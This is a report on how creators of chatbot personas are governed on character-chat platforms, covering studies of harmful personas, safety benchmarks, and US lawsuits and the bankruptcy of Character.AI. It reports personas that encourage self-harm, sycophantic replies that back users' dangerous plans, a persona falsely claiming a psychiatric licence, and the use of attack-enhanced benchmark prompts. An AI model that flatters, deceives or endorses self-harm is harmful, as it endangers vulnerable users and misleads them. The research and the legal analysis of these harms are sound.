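# Governing the People Who Create Personas on Character-Chat Platforms

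## Persona creators, their platforms and the harms at issue

A character-chat platform is a website or app where some users write characters and others talk to them. Each character, or persona, is a text containing a name, an opening message and often notes on personality and backstory. A large language model (the underlying model) uses this text to generate the character's replies. The person who writes and publishes a persona is its creator, usually an unpaid amateur. Governing creators means using rules, checks, rewards and penalties to influence what they publish. This is separate from making the underlying model safe, although both affect every chat.

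Most of what is known concerns Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021. In a January complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) said it had over 20 million monthly active users. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports roughly 21 million accounts in the United States, over 2 million of them belonging to minors. The platform is still running while a court considers its sale. It held about 18 million personas in 2025, according to a figure cited in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). Among its competitors, JanitorAI gives an undated count of over 1.4 million public personas in its *FAQ*. SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and Chub AI offer much the same service, though Chub AI is mainly a library of "character cards", files of persona text that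 users can load into other chat software.

### From the creation form to a stranger's chat

Writing a persona takes no technical skill. Kieserman and colleagues documented in 2025 that Character.AI's form has five text fields, only two of which are required. A hypothetical railway enthusiast could therefore share a stationmaster called Mr Pettifer by filling in two fields.

| Field | Limit (characters of text) | What the creator enters |
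|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | Mr Pettifer |
| Tagline | 50 | Stationmaster, 1952. The last train has gone. |
| Description | 500 | A gruff widower who has run a village station for thirty years and disapproves of hurry |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | A short scene: rain, an empty platform, and Mr Pettifer announcing that the next train leaves at 6.15 in the morning |
| Definition | 32,000 | A page of notes: he knows nothing that happened after 1952, he makes tea for stranded passengers, he never leaves the station. Some sample dialogue follows |

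The creator can add a picture, a voice and up to five tags. Tags help users find personas and, on some sites, avoid them. JanitorAI, for example, lets users block tags they dislike. It also separates "Limited" personas, which are suitable for a general audience, from "Limitless" ones. A checkbox on Character.AI's form keeps the definition private, so users can chat with Mr Pettifer without seeing the notes that define him. Finally, the creator chooses who can see the persona. A public persona, the default, appears in search, an unlisted one opens only for people with the link, and only the creator can open a private one.

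Character.AI also runs a crude check for banned words as the creator enters the text. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that it stops some slurs and profanity, but they also found a persona whose text described it as a paedophile. They reported the persona, but it was still on the platform several months later.

Mr Pettifer passes and goes public. A stranger who searches for trains finds his picture and tagline, opens a page with his description, his creator's username and a running count of interactions, and starts a chat. The greeting appears, and the stranger asks whether there is anywhere to sleep. The platform gives the underlying model the creator's text and the conversation so far, and the model writes Mr Pettifer's answer. It might add details the creator never decided on, such as a fire and a bench in the waiting room.

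Kieserman and colleagues tested which fields the model receives by making 40 copies of one persona, each with its age in only one field: the tagline, description, greeting or definition. When asked its age, the persona answered correctly 39 times and declined to answer once, so all four fields reach the model. They then made 50 more copies with contradictory ages in different fields. No field consistently took precedence, and copies with more contradictions were more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in their text. A creator's instructions therefore influence a persona's behaviour but do not guarantee it. Reddit users in the same study complained of a persona that proposed marriage after a single compliment, and of family role-play that turned flirtatious unprompted.

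Mr Pettifer's creator wrote a page or two. A stranger who chats with the persona for an hour may read far more than that, and the model writes everything after the greeting. The greeting may not be in the creator's own words either, because another checkbox makes the model vary it for each new chat.

### Who the creators are

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) provides the widest view of this population. Between July 2024 and January 2025, its crawler collected data on 1,266,245 users and 3,023,955 personas. The median user had made two personas and had four followers. The median persona had 373 chats and one like.

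Attention is very uneven. About 48,000 personas, or 1.6%, accounted for over 80% of all interactions, and 2.6% of users received over 80% of the follows. The ten most-followed creators each had 135,000 to 350,000 followers and had made 100 to 700 personas, and each creator's personas had drawn between 216 million and almost a billion chats. A platform could change what most people encounter by concentrating on a few tens of thousands of personas, but to keep something out of the catalogue altogether, it has to deal with a million or so hobbyists, most of whom have almost no audience.

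Most personas are also thin. Only 33% had a description (Lee and Joseph call it the "long description"), and only 4% had a definition. The 4% is best read as a minimum, because Lee and Joseph do not say how they treated definitions that creators had hidden, and a crawler that reads public pages would ordinarily record a hidden definition as empty. It is also an average over personas that hardly anyone opens, so it does not measure how many chats use a definition. Whether a persona has a hidden definition matters to a reviewer, who can judge a name and a greeting from the public page but not 32,000 characters of hidden instructions.

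The way the crawler found users skews the other figures too. It started with creators on the homepage and moved outwards through the lists of people they followed, so it could never reach a user whom nobody in the sample followed. The typical creator is therefore probably more obscure than the medians suggest. The crawler also took at most five personas per user, which gives casual creators more weight in the persona figures than their share of all personas. A software bug also left out 193,570 personas with long greetings, which were quite possibly the more elaborate ones.

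In a second crawl, between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues started from a list of personas curated by Character.AI and then gathered every public persona by the same creators. They ended with 5,761,412 personas from 337,863 creators, an average of about 17 each. This does not really conflict with Lee and Joseph's median of two, because the starting point affects which creators a crawl finds. Kieserman's crawl leans towards people who have made something popular, while Lee and Joseph's includes many who tried making personas once or twice. Rules, training and penalties that suit the creators of popular personas may never reach these occasional creators, who may not come back to read them.

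Many creators have been children. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Half were aged 13 to 17, 61.9% were female or non-binary, and 59% made their own personas. People who join a product's fan server are its keenest users, so these percentages do not describe the whole platform. They also predate November 2025, when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. No under-18 accounts will pass to the buyer in the pending sale, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Still, teenagers may well have made a good part of the existing catalogue, and sanctions designed for adult publishers will sometimes have been applied to young teenagers.

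### Why people create

The evidence on why creators make personas is weaker than the evidence on what they make. Kieserman and colleagues studied motives through 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, which mix people who write personas with people who only chat, and they interviewed no creators. Two purposes stand out in the posts, intimate role-play and storytelling. The role-play ranges from being looked after to explicit sex. In storytelling, posters finish fan fiction they had abandoned, get past writer's block, or enjoy a co-author whose next line they cannot predict. Some posters also rehearse situations that have distressed them in real life, in a setting where nobody can get hurt. One poster had an ordinary reason to make a persona, which was that they loved the Victorian era and could not find a decent persona for it.

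None of this fully explains why people publish personas they could keep private. The public default must be part of the reason, but the wish for an audience is a larger part. Lee and Joseph found that some personas were actually notices. Their creators used the greeting to invite requests or advertise their social media accounts, because the platform gave them no better way to address their followers. Elsewhere, creators take commissions and run contests.

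Kieserman and colleagues coded 1,468 of the most popular English-language personas and 1,000 chosen at random. The popular personas more often featured an intimate relationship with the reader (63% against 51% of the random sample), an imbalance of power (26% against 16%), obsessive or controlling attachment (18% against 9%) and violence (22% against 12%). They less often used characters from existing films, games or books (39% against 57%). The violence category is broad enough to include a gangster's job title or a promise to kill for the reader, and the coders did not find the language especially graphic. Interaction counts are public, so any creator can see which personas do well. The comparison does not show whether readers seek this material out or the platform's ranking puts it in front of them.

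Creators disagree about how responsible they are for what their personas do. In the Reddit posts, some accepted the blame when a persona behaved badly and took it down to rework it, while others wrote disclaimers into the greeting. Kieserman and colleagues identify creators' sense of responsibility as a gap in the research. This gap matters because a rule that asks creators to take care works best on those who feel responsible for the outcome.

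### The harms

Lee and Joseph judged the large majority of the catalogue to be fairly benign fan fiction of a kind that other sites have carried for years. The best attempt to count the rest is *Character Flaws*, a 2025 report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks. Its analysts searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for personas active on 31 January 2025, using search terms suited to each site and type of harm.

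The analysts found over 10,000 personas that presented as sexualised minors or offered role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, which had 7,140 personas directly labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 more labelled as underage characters for abusive scenarios. The analysts encountered over 100 on the other four platforms. The gap is large enough that Chub AI surely had more of this material, but its exact size is less reliable because a keyword search finds what creators label openly. Where a site removes such labels, creators have reason to disguise their personas, and a search will miss them. The analysts did not chat with the personas, so the counts describe what creators offered and don't show what the models would have produced.

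A persona's stated age is weak evidence of harm by itself. In Kieserman and colleagues' two samples, roughly one persona in twenty included a character explicitly aged 13 to 17. Much of this is to be expected, since many of the platform's users are teenagers and many stories are set in schools. A reviewer has to look for a young character in a sexual scenario, and creators can leave either the age or the sexual content implicit.

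For eating disorders and self-harm, Graphika describes types of persona but gives no total. Some are companions who approve of the behaviour and claim to share it, while others are "coaches" who bully the user into going further. Individual examples had drawn from 3,000 to over 15,000 chats. Most of their creators belonged to online communities that long predate chatbots and had adopted personas as another tool. No platform had more than 50 violent extremist personas, which included imitations of mass shooters and of Hitler, in catalogues that Graphika put at "tens or hundreds of thousands". Character.AI has millions of personas, so the share there is even smaller. The extremist personas that spread an ideology without any erotic purpose seemed to come from individuals acting alone.

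Two further harms involve far more chats, and the first comes from personas that pose as professionals. A persona called "Psychologist", whose greeting introduces it as one, had drawn 197 million chats in Lee and Joseph's data and was the ninth most used in the crawl. It has no training and no duty of care, and a user in distress may forget that. Yet some Reddit posters in Kieserman and colleagues' study found personas more empathetic than the professionals they had met, so removing all such personas would take away something people value. Lee and Joseph suggest that it is easy to put a warning label on such a greeting but harder to control the conversation that follows.

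The second is the imitation of real people. Lee and Joseph traced 2.2 billion interactions to personas of living celebrities, athletes and members of K-pop bands. Much of this continues the old practice of writing fiction about famous people. It becomes more serious when the persona says degrading or sexual things in the person's name, or when the person imitated is a victim. Graphika, for example, found at least three dehumanising imitations of George Floyd, whom police killed in 2020.

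Counting personas therefore leads to quite different priorities than counting chats. The danger is also not always visible in a persona's text. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families have sued Character.AI over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves. The persona in the best-known case played a character from *Game of Thrones*, so a search for harmful labels would not have found it.

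### Four levers, and where to look for evidence

There are four main ways to influence creators. Reputation systems use rankings, follower counts and badges such as verified status to raise or lower a creator's standing with readers. Liability makes a creator or a platform legally responsible for the damage a persona causes. In review, staff or software check a persona before other users can find it or after someone reports it, and remove it if it breaks the rules. Payment gives creators a share of what their personas earn, which the platform can withhold.

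Few researchers have tested any of these on persona creators, but older platforms have longer records. Roblox users build games for one another, and Minecraft players run their own servers with their own rules. Reddit leaves most moderation to volunteers in each forum, and mod repositories host hobbyists' alterations to commercial video games. Like character-chat platforms, all of them depend on large numbers of amateurs making things for strangers, and often the makers or the audience are young. Blake and colleagues cite figures of over 32 million Roblox users under 13, and of 43% of Minecraft players between 15 and 21.

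The comparison is weakest when it comes to inspecting content, because a persona produces new text in every chat. A Reddit post stays the same until its author edits it, and a mod works roughly the same way on every computer. Kieserman and colleagues contrast personas with stories on Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site where writers tag their work with warnings. They note that those stories exist before anyone reads them, while a model writes its replies during the conversation, so nobody can review those replies beforehand. They conclude that platforms will probably have to audit what personas say in chats as well as what creators write.

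Multiplayer games are a closer comparison, since nobody can foresee what players will do to each other. But moderators can warn or ban players, whereas the unforeseen conduct in a character chat comes from a model that the platform, or sometimes the user, has chosen. The chat is also private, with no bystanders to report a problem, and the only person who sees it may have asked for it. So findings from Roblox or Reddit about how creators respond to money, status or an explained removal have a fair chance of applying to personas, but findings about how well reviewers catch bad content before release apply only to what the creator wrote.

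## How much of a persona's behaviour its creator controls

Rules, rewards and penalties can change what creators write, but a model generates the persona's replies. Anyone who governs creators therefore needs to know how much of a persona's behaviour comes from the text its creator wrote.

The platform often trains the underlying model further for role-play and gives it extra instructions, and it may filter the model's output. Kieserman and colleagues note that Character.AI also adds AI-generated "chat starters" to a persona's public page. A creator who dislikes how a persona behaves can rewrite its text but can't retrain the model.

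### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

Wei, Zhang and Tyson made the broadest measurement in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2026). They tested 16 popular platforms, from Character.AI and JanitorAI (over 100 million monthly visits each) to Botify AI (about half a million). On each platform they took 100 popular personas and 100 chosen at random from the default listing.

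Wei and colleagues took their 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public set of prompts for testing whether a model produces harmful content. The prompts cover 16 categories, including fraud, manipulation and false beliefs, and the researchers used the harder "attack-enhanced" versions. On each platform, they divided the full set at random among the popular personas, 50 questions to each, and did the same for the random personas. They started a new chat for every question and asked it twice in a row, because some personas give a fixed first reply whatever the user writes.

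Another model, MD-Judge, then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as unsafe. On 500 answers labelled by the researchers, MD-Judge was right 85% of the time. A persona's "unsafety score" is the share of questions it answered unsafely. Sexual content did not count against personas that the platform allows to produce it.

On average, the 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The platforms ranged from just under 39% (LoveScape) to 80% (Joyland), and Character.AI had the third-lowest rate. No general-purpose model exceeded 25%. Some of the widest gaps were on questions that invite stereotypes or false beliefs, where the general-purpose models' rates were close to zero and the typical platform's was about 60%. Personas that were not supposed to produce sexual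 content still failed 46% of the questions in that category.

### Platform differences and character differences

Wei and colleagues also compared personas within each platform. On all 16 platforms, safety scores varied more than they would have if the personas were equally safe and differed only in which 50 questions they happened to receive. The researchers then used a model to label each persona's occupation, personality and relationship to the reader from its public text, and subtracted the platform's average from each persona's score.

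| Kind of persona | Average difference from its platform's score |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal, sex worker or adult content creator | More than +0.15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +0.13 |
| Enemy of the reader | +0.08 |
| Friend of the reader | −0.04 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −0.10 |

The gap between the safest and least safe platforms is about 0.41, compared with about 0.23 between the safest and riskiest personalities. If traits had the same effect on every platform, a villain on LoveScape would score about 0.54 and a humble persona on Joyland about 0.70. This suggests that the platform matters more than the type of character, and that a campaign to make creators write nicer characters would leave most of the problem in place.

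These are correlations, however. A platform's score reflects its model, instructions and filters, and the creators it attracts. People who want to write explicit or brutal characters will tend to choose a permissive site, and their personas raise that site's average. Subtracting the average hides this part of the creators' influence. The traits are also broad labels taken from public text, so they probably understate what a determined creator can do with a long hidden definition.

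On all nine platforms that have both adult and non-adult personas, those marked as adult scored as less safe overall, and the difference was statistically significant on five. It is hard to separate the creator's influence from the platform's here, because the creator may choose the adult-content setting but the platform decides how it affects the model.

Popular personas were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, significantly so on eight, with differences of up to 0.1. Users may prefer less safe personas, or platforms may promote them. Either possibility matters for how platforms rank personas. Wei and colleagues suspect this pattern weakens platforms' incentive to tighten safety, because stricter measures could make their most-used personas less appealing.

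### Changing one thing at a time

A cleaner test keeps the persona the same and changes the model. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,300 test settings, each with a short character description, a simulated user and a situation designed to provoke a particular harm. All of them were run on ten models, in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. On average, 3.8% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna became unsafe, compared with 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. The character descriptions were identical, so creators cannot account for that gap. The models ran without any platform's own training or filters, so the result shows how much the choice of model can matter, but not how much it explains the differences between actual platforms.

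Training for role-play may explain some of the rest. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, examined 95 models, each trained to play one character. Their average safety score on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.5 before training to 74.8 after. The risk varied with the character's traits, so the choice of character still mattered.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) shows more clearly what a creator's text does by itself, because it compared models given a persona with the same models without one. At the start of a conversation, the models with personas complied with harmful requests more often. Over a long conversation, they drifted back towards the behaviour of the models without personas. The models with personas were also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A creator's text can therefore make a model less safe, but at least on this measure, its influence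 fades as the chat goes on.

### What single questions miss

The 65.1% figure is the failure rate on difficult questions from one benchmark, most of which few readers would ask a persona, so it does not mean that two-thirds of ordinary chats go wrong. It also describes the platforms' models as they were in 2025. Several newer models did well in Liao and colleagues' tests, although one 2026 model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, still failed in 40.6% of conversations.

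Single-question tests also miss harm that develops slowly. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the average unsafe rate rose from 9.8% in one-turn conversations to 28.1% in seven-turn ones. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 84% did so later than the first reply. This is compatible with *Persistent Personas?*, in which models refused more unsafe requests as conversations went on. Liao and colleagues' simulated users kept pushing towards a harm, and one bad reply made the whole conversation count as unsafe, so longer conversations gave the models more chances to fail.

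*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Character.AI in this longer form. Its nine simulated users had conditions such as depression, an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress, or the misogynistic outlook of the "incel" subculture. Each simulated user first had a getting-acquainted chat with a persona, then went through scenarios such as planning to skip meals or describing nightly drinking. The main study used Replika, an app in which each user has a single companion, and a model classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. For Character.AI, the researchers chose two widely used, neutral personas, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and avoided those with names like "Toxic Girlfriend".

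Of the 1,586 replies from these two personas, 35.7% were harmful. Most of the harm came from personas agreeing with users. When a simulated user announced a risky plan and the persona replied supportively, the reply was harmful 60.3% of the time. Disapproval, fear and disappointment each made up less than 1% of replies. Nothing suggests that the creators of these personas asked for this behaviour, though a hidden definition could have contributed. Two personas are too few to give a rate for the platform, and the simulated users raised dangerous subjects far more often than real ones would. Still, the result is strong evidence that a persona can do harm without any sign of it on its public page, so a reviewer would not have been wrong to approve "Boyfriend".

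The user's own state matters too. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults use a replica of a character-chat platform for a week and then stop for a week. All the personas ran on the same model. Participants with few signs of depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed fairly stable. In the more vulnerable groups, mood improved during use but then fluctuated more, and some participants' depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped. Flagged content also appeared at less predictable points in these groups' chats. The study can't show that the personas caused the decline, because every participant used them. But the results are a reason to doubt that any persona is equally safe for all users, and a creator can't know who will open the chat.

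### Dark fiction needs unsafe characters

Some of the unsafe answers in these studies are what a reader would want from the character. Wei and colleagues say that fiction with only inoffensive characters would be shallow, and they do not want platforms to eliminate every unsafe conversation. In their conference slides, they imagine a reader telling an abrasive anime heroine about feeling suicidal. A stock refusal would be out of character, and a blocked message may drive the reader away, but the cruel reply that would suit her could be dangerous.

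Safer models also give creators less control over how a villain behaves. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) ranked models by how well they play villains and found that those known for strong safety training did disproportionately badly. They tended to replace scheming with impulsive aggression, probably because safety training penalises deceptive language more than plain hostility.

However, not every unsafe answer serves the story. Wei and colleagues accept that readers may expect foul language from a gangster, but object when the gangster gives advice on real crimes. A fictional fraudster can be charming, greedy and convincing without explaining a fraud that would work in real life. A platform can therefore leave creators considerable freedom over a character's morals while holding the model to a stricter standard on instructions and on replies to a reader in danger. Drawing that line is harder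 when the harm lies in the relationship itself. Jealous and unfaithful lovers are common in romantic fiction, yet GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model in Liao and colleagues' tests, failed 27% of the conversations about infidelity.

### Predicting which personas are less safe

If personas' traits correlate with their safety, software might be able to identify the riskier personas without chatting to them. Wei and colleagues trained classifiers to do this using each persona's labelled traits, popularity and adult-content setting. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.81.

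F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged personas that really are less safe, and recall is the share of less safe personas that the classifier flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 personas are less safe. A classifier that catches 81 of them and wrongly flags 19 others has an F1 of 0.81, as does one that catches 96 and wrongly flags 41. The second would burden about twice as many innocent creators, and Wei and colleagues' F1 scores do not show which kind of classifier they have.

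The task was also easier than real screening because it left out the personas that are hardest to judge. A persona counted as "less safe" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and as "safer" if its score was below the mean. The task excluded everything in between, which is about a third of all personas if the scores follow a bell curve. According to the slides, "less safe" is also relative to the platform's own average, so on a platform like Joyland, a persona could count as "safer" and still give unsafe answers to most of the questions.

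Results for individual categories were weaker, with the best F1 ranging from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats. One likely reason is that 50 questions spread over 16 categories leave only about three per category for each persona, which made the scores the classifier had to predict unreliable. Wei and colleagues expect better results from a platform's own classifier, which could use the hidden definition. Even so, such predictions are better suited to ordering a review queue than to deciding penalties, because a prediction about a type of character is not evidence that a particular creator broke a rule.

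### Sorting harms by source

The experiments suggest a way to trace a particular harm to its source, although none of them tested the whole procedure. A reviewer first reads everything the creator wrote, including the definition. If the text breaks a rule, there is no need to test the model. If it doesn't, the reviewer repeats the troubling conversation with a neutral persona on the same model. If the harm appears just as often, it comes from the model or the platform's settings. If it becomes much rarer, the original text contributes to it, even though no single line breaks a rule. Running the original persona on a safer model then shows whether changing the model would be enough. Each version needs many runs because the replies vary.

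| Where the harm arises | Example | Who can best prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| In the persona's text | The Character.AI persona whose text described it as a paedophile | The creator, by not writing it, and the platform, by checking the text |
| Only in the chat | A neutral "Boyfriend" persona that supports a reader's plan to stop eating | The platform, through its choice of model, training and filters |
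| In the text and the model together | A persona that opens by talking about its own self-harm, on a model that goes on to encourage the reader's | Mainly the platform, which can test the combination; the creator can help by revising the text |

The example in the last row is based on Graphika's finding that some self-harm personas began by describing their own behaviour without immediately encouraging the reader to copy it. A creator might intend such an opening as a sympathetic portrait. It might remain one if the model expresses concern, but could become dangerous if the model agrees with everything. The creator can test the persona in a few chats, but only the platform can run hundreds and see what happens with other readers.

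One persona can cause more than one kind of harm, so it is better to classify the harms than the personas. For example, the creator of the "Psychologist" persona can correct the false claim in its greeting but not the advice the model gives.

Control is divided differently when users choose the model themselves. Graphika found character cards on Chub AI that advertised how well particular commercial models would role-play abusive scenarios involving children. A site that only hosts such a card can remove it, but can't remove copies that users have already downloaded. Only the model's supplier can then block the replies, and nobody can if the model runs on the user's own computer.

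## Who is legally answerable for a harmful persona

Four parties could be legally answerable when a persona harms someone: its creator, the platform, the company that supplied the underlying model, and the user in the chat.

| Party | Likely grounds for liability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Crimes such as stalking, defamation or copyright infringement in the text they wrote | Often anonymous, with little money, and did not write the replies |
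| Platform | Unsafe design, failure to warn, deceptive claims, breach of chatbot laws | Immunity for hosting users' text, and free-speech defences |
| Model supplier | Supplying a defective component, or knowingly helping the platform do wrong | May have had no part in designing the product |
| Chatting user | What they do with a reply, such as sending it to someone as a threat | Is usually the person harmed |

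The best-known lawsuits are American and target platforms. American law also gives platforms their strongest protection, so the reach of that protection matters most.

### Hosting immunity and the model's replies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops US courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *A win for online speech in Patterson v. Meta*, the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that Congress feared sites might stop moderating altogether, or delete anything controversial, if they were liable for every post.

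The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and it protects a site only against claims over information from another provider. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, which clearly includes a persona's creator. If a persona's greeting falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the creator but probably not the platform.

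The replies are harder to classify, because the platform's own model writes them. The model adds things that neither the creator nor the user supplied, as when it gave Mr Pettifer's waiting room a fire and a bench. That makes the platform at least partly responsible for the content. A platform could argue that the model is a neutral tool that only processes what the creator and the user typed, but most informed opinion leans towards holding the platform responsible. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in a non-binding remark during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, and a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article concluded that Section 230 "likely does not protect" AI-generated content.

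The immunity is probably strongest for a site that only stores persona text and lets users connect a model from elsewhere, because the site writes neither the text nor the replies.

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's design, even where users wrote the harmful content, but courts disagree about whether this works. In a ruling reproduced in the *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), Massachusetts's highest court let the state pursue claims that Meta had designed its platform to make children use it compulsively and had misled the public about safety. A New York appeals court rejected design claims in *Patterson v. Meta*, warning that allowing them could "result in the end of the Internet as we know it", according to Hogan Lovells. It is therefore uncertain whether a parent who sued a character-chat platform for recommending a harmful persona would succeed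 if the complaint were about the creator's text alone.

### The Character.AI cases

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company (Character Technologies), its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of chats, mainly with personas of *Game of Thrones* characters such as Daenerys Targaryen. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but the court let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it did not determine what caused his death.

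The main obstacle was that US courts do not usually treat words and ideas as "products", which makes it difficult to sue over them under product liability law. The court held that Character.AI was a product so far as the harm came from defects in the app, but not so far as it came from the ideas expressed in the chats. It pointed to the alleged lack of age checks, the absence of any way to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms as defects in the app.

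Because of this division, the court did not need to know who had written the Daenerys persona, and its order does not identify the creator. The court discussed authorship only briefly, accepting the allegation that custom characters "rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data" although users' inputs influence them. The allegation fits the experiments in which the same character description was far safer on some models than on others. The order does not mention Section 230.

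The company's main defence was free speech. The court agreed that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The judge doubted whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model picks the words. A persona's creator is an obvious candidate for that person, since the creator's choices about character and plot shape the output. The defendants had instead based their argument on the rights of listeners. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the court had not considered "the full array of rights-holders".

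The law professor Eric Goldman argued in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that strings of words are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking. He suggested that the defendants had avoided answering it so that they could still deny being the publisher in other cases, such as defamation suits. Goldman also rejected the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas, arguing that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app expresses. His objection works better for human mannerisms, which are part of how a character speaks, than for a missing button for reporting harmful chats.

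The ruling also kept Google in the case as a possible supplier of a defective component. Garcia alleged that the model had originated at Google and that Google had provided computing services tailored to the start-up. The court relied on how closely the two companies had allegedly worked together, and said that merely publishing technology which another company then imitates would not be enough. The ruling is therefore narrower than Goldman feared, since Goldman thought it could make any company liable if it lets others build on its model. Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it had not created any part of the app.

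None of these questions reached trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the amount is undisclosed. The 2025 order is still a preliminary ruling by one trial court, which other judges can follow or ignore.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as the first state action against an AI chatbot. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the state's Attorney General accuses the company and its founders of unfair and deceptive practices, including false assurances that the app was safe for children. He acknowledges that users make personas, but alleges that the company also made many, some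 to follow market trends or promote the brand. He argues that it makes no difference who wrote a persona, because the company controls the model's training and filters. In his view, whatever a persona says in a chat is therefore the company's own content, and Section 230 does not apply.

Kentucky made further allegations public in October. They include chats from 2025 in which personas encouraged users to starve or injure themselves, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). The circumstances of those chats are unclear. To blame a creator, Kentucky would have to show which persona produced each reply and what its definition contained, but the state's theory for blaming the company does not require this.

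*Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), filed on 1 May, concerns a single persona. The Pennsylvania Department of State describes how an investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose public page read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The persona had drawn about 45,500 interactions. The investigator said he felt sad and empty, and Emilie offered an assessment. When asked about its qualifications, the persona claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a false licence number.

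The Emilie case is the clearest example of a harm that a creator and a model may have produced together. The creator presumably wrote the title on the public page. The model probably made up the licence number, since it appeared only when the investigator asked, though a hidden definition could have instructed the model to claim a licence. State law forbids unlicensed people to present themselves as doctors, even by using a title, so the public page alone might break the law. Yet Pennsylvania sued only the company. The remedy it wants helps explain why, because an order against Emilie's creator would remove one persona, and the investigator's search had found many.

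The law firm Dechert describes Emilie as user-created. It reports that the company's defence is that its characters are fictional and every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, so nobody could reasonably rely on what they say. A New York bill that passed the state senate in May 2026 would stop operators from avoiding liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have already restricted AI mental health services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, places its duties on the operator, whoever wrote the persona. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

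### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed high legal costs, difficulty making a profit, and investors' worries about litigation, according to a sworn declaration described in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

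A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bidding for the platform. The investment firm Octave Advisors is funding it, Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Character Technologies values the bid at over $32 million, and The News International reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character Technologies holds. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and Character Technologies expects to complete them around the end of the month, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

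The dispute over the sale has been about privacy. The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. oppose transferring users' data, as Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The judge at first did not require an independent privacy ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), but the court has since appointed one.

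The buyer gets the personas that creators have made. The company promises that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The exclusion of under-18 accounts also covers their associated data. If that data includes personas, the catalogue would lose those made by minors.

If a platform is sold in bankruptcy, liability for past harm may not pass to the buyer. US bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take a company's assets free of claims against the seller, and it puts most private lawsuits against the seller on hold. States can generally continue cases that enforce public-protection laws, but they have to collect any money through the bankruptcy. The new owner could therefore run the same personas without being liable for harm they caused before the sale, although it would be responsible for any harm they cause afterward.

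### Europe, Britain and China

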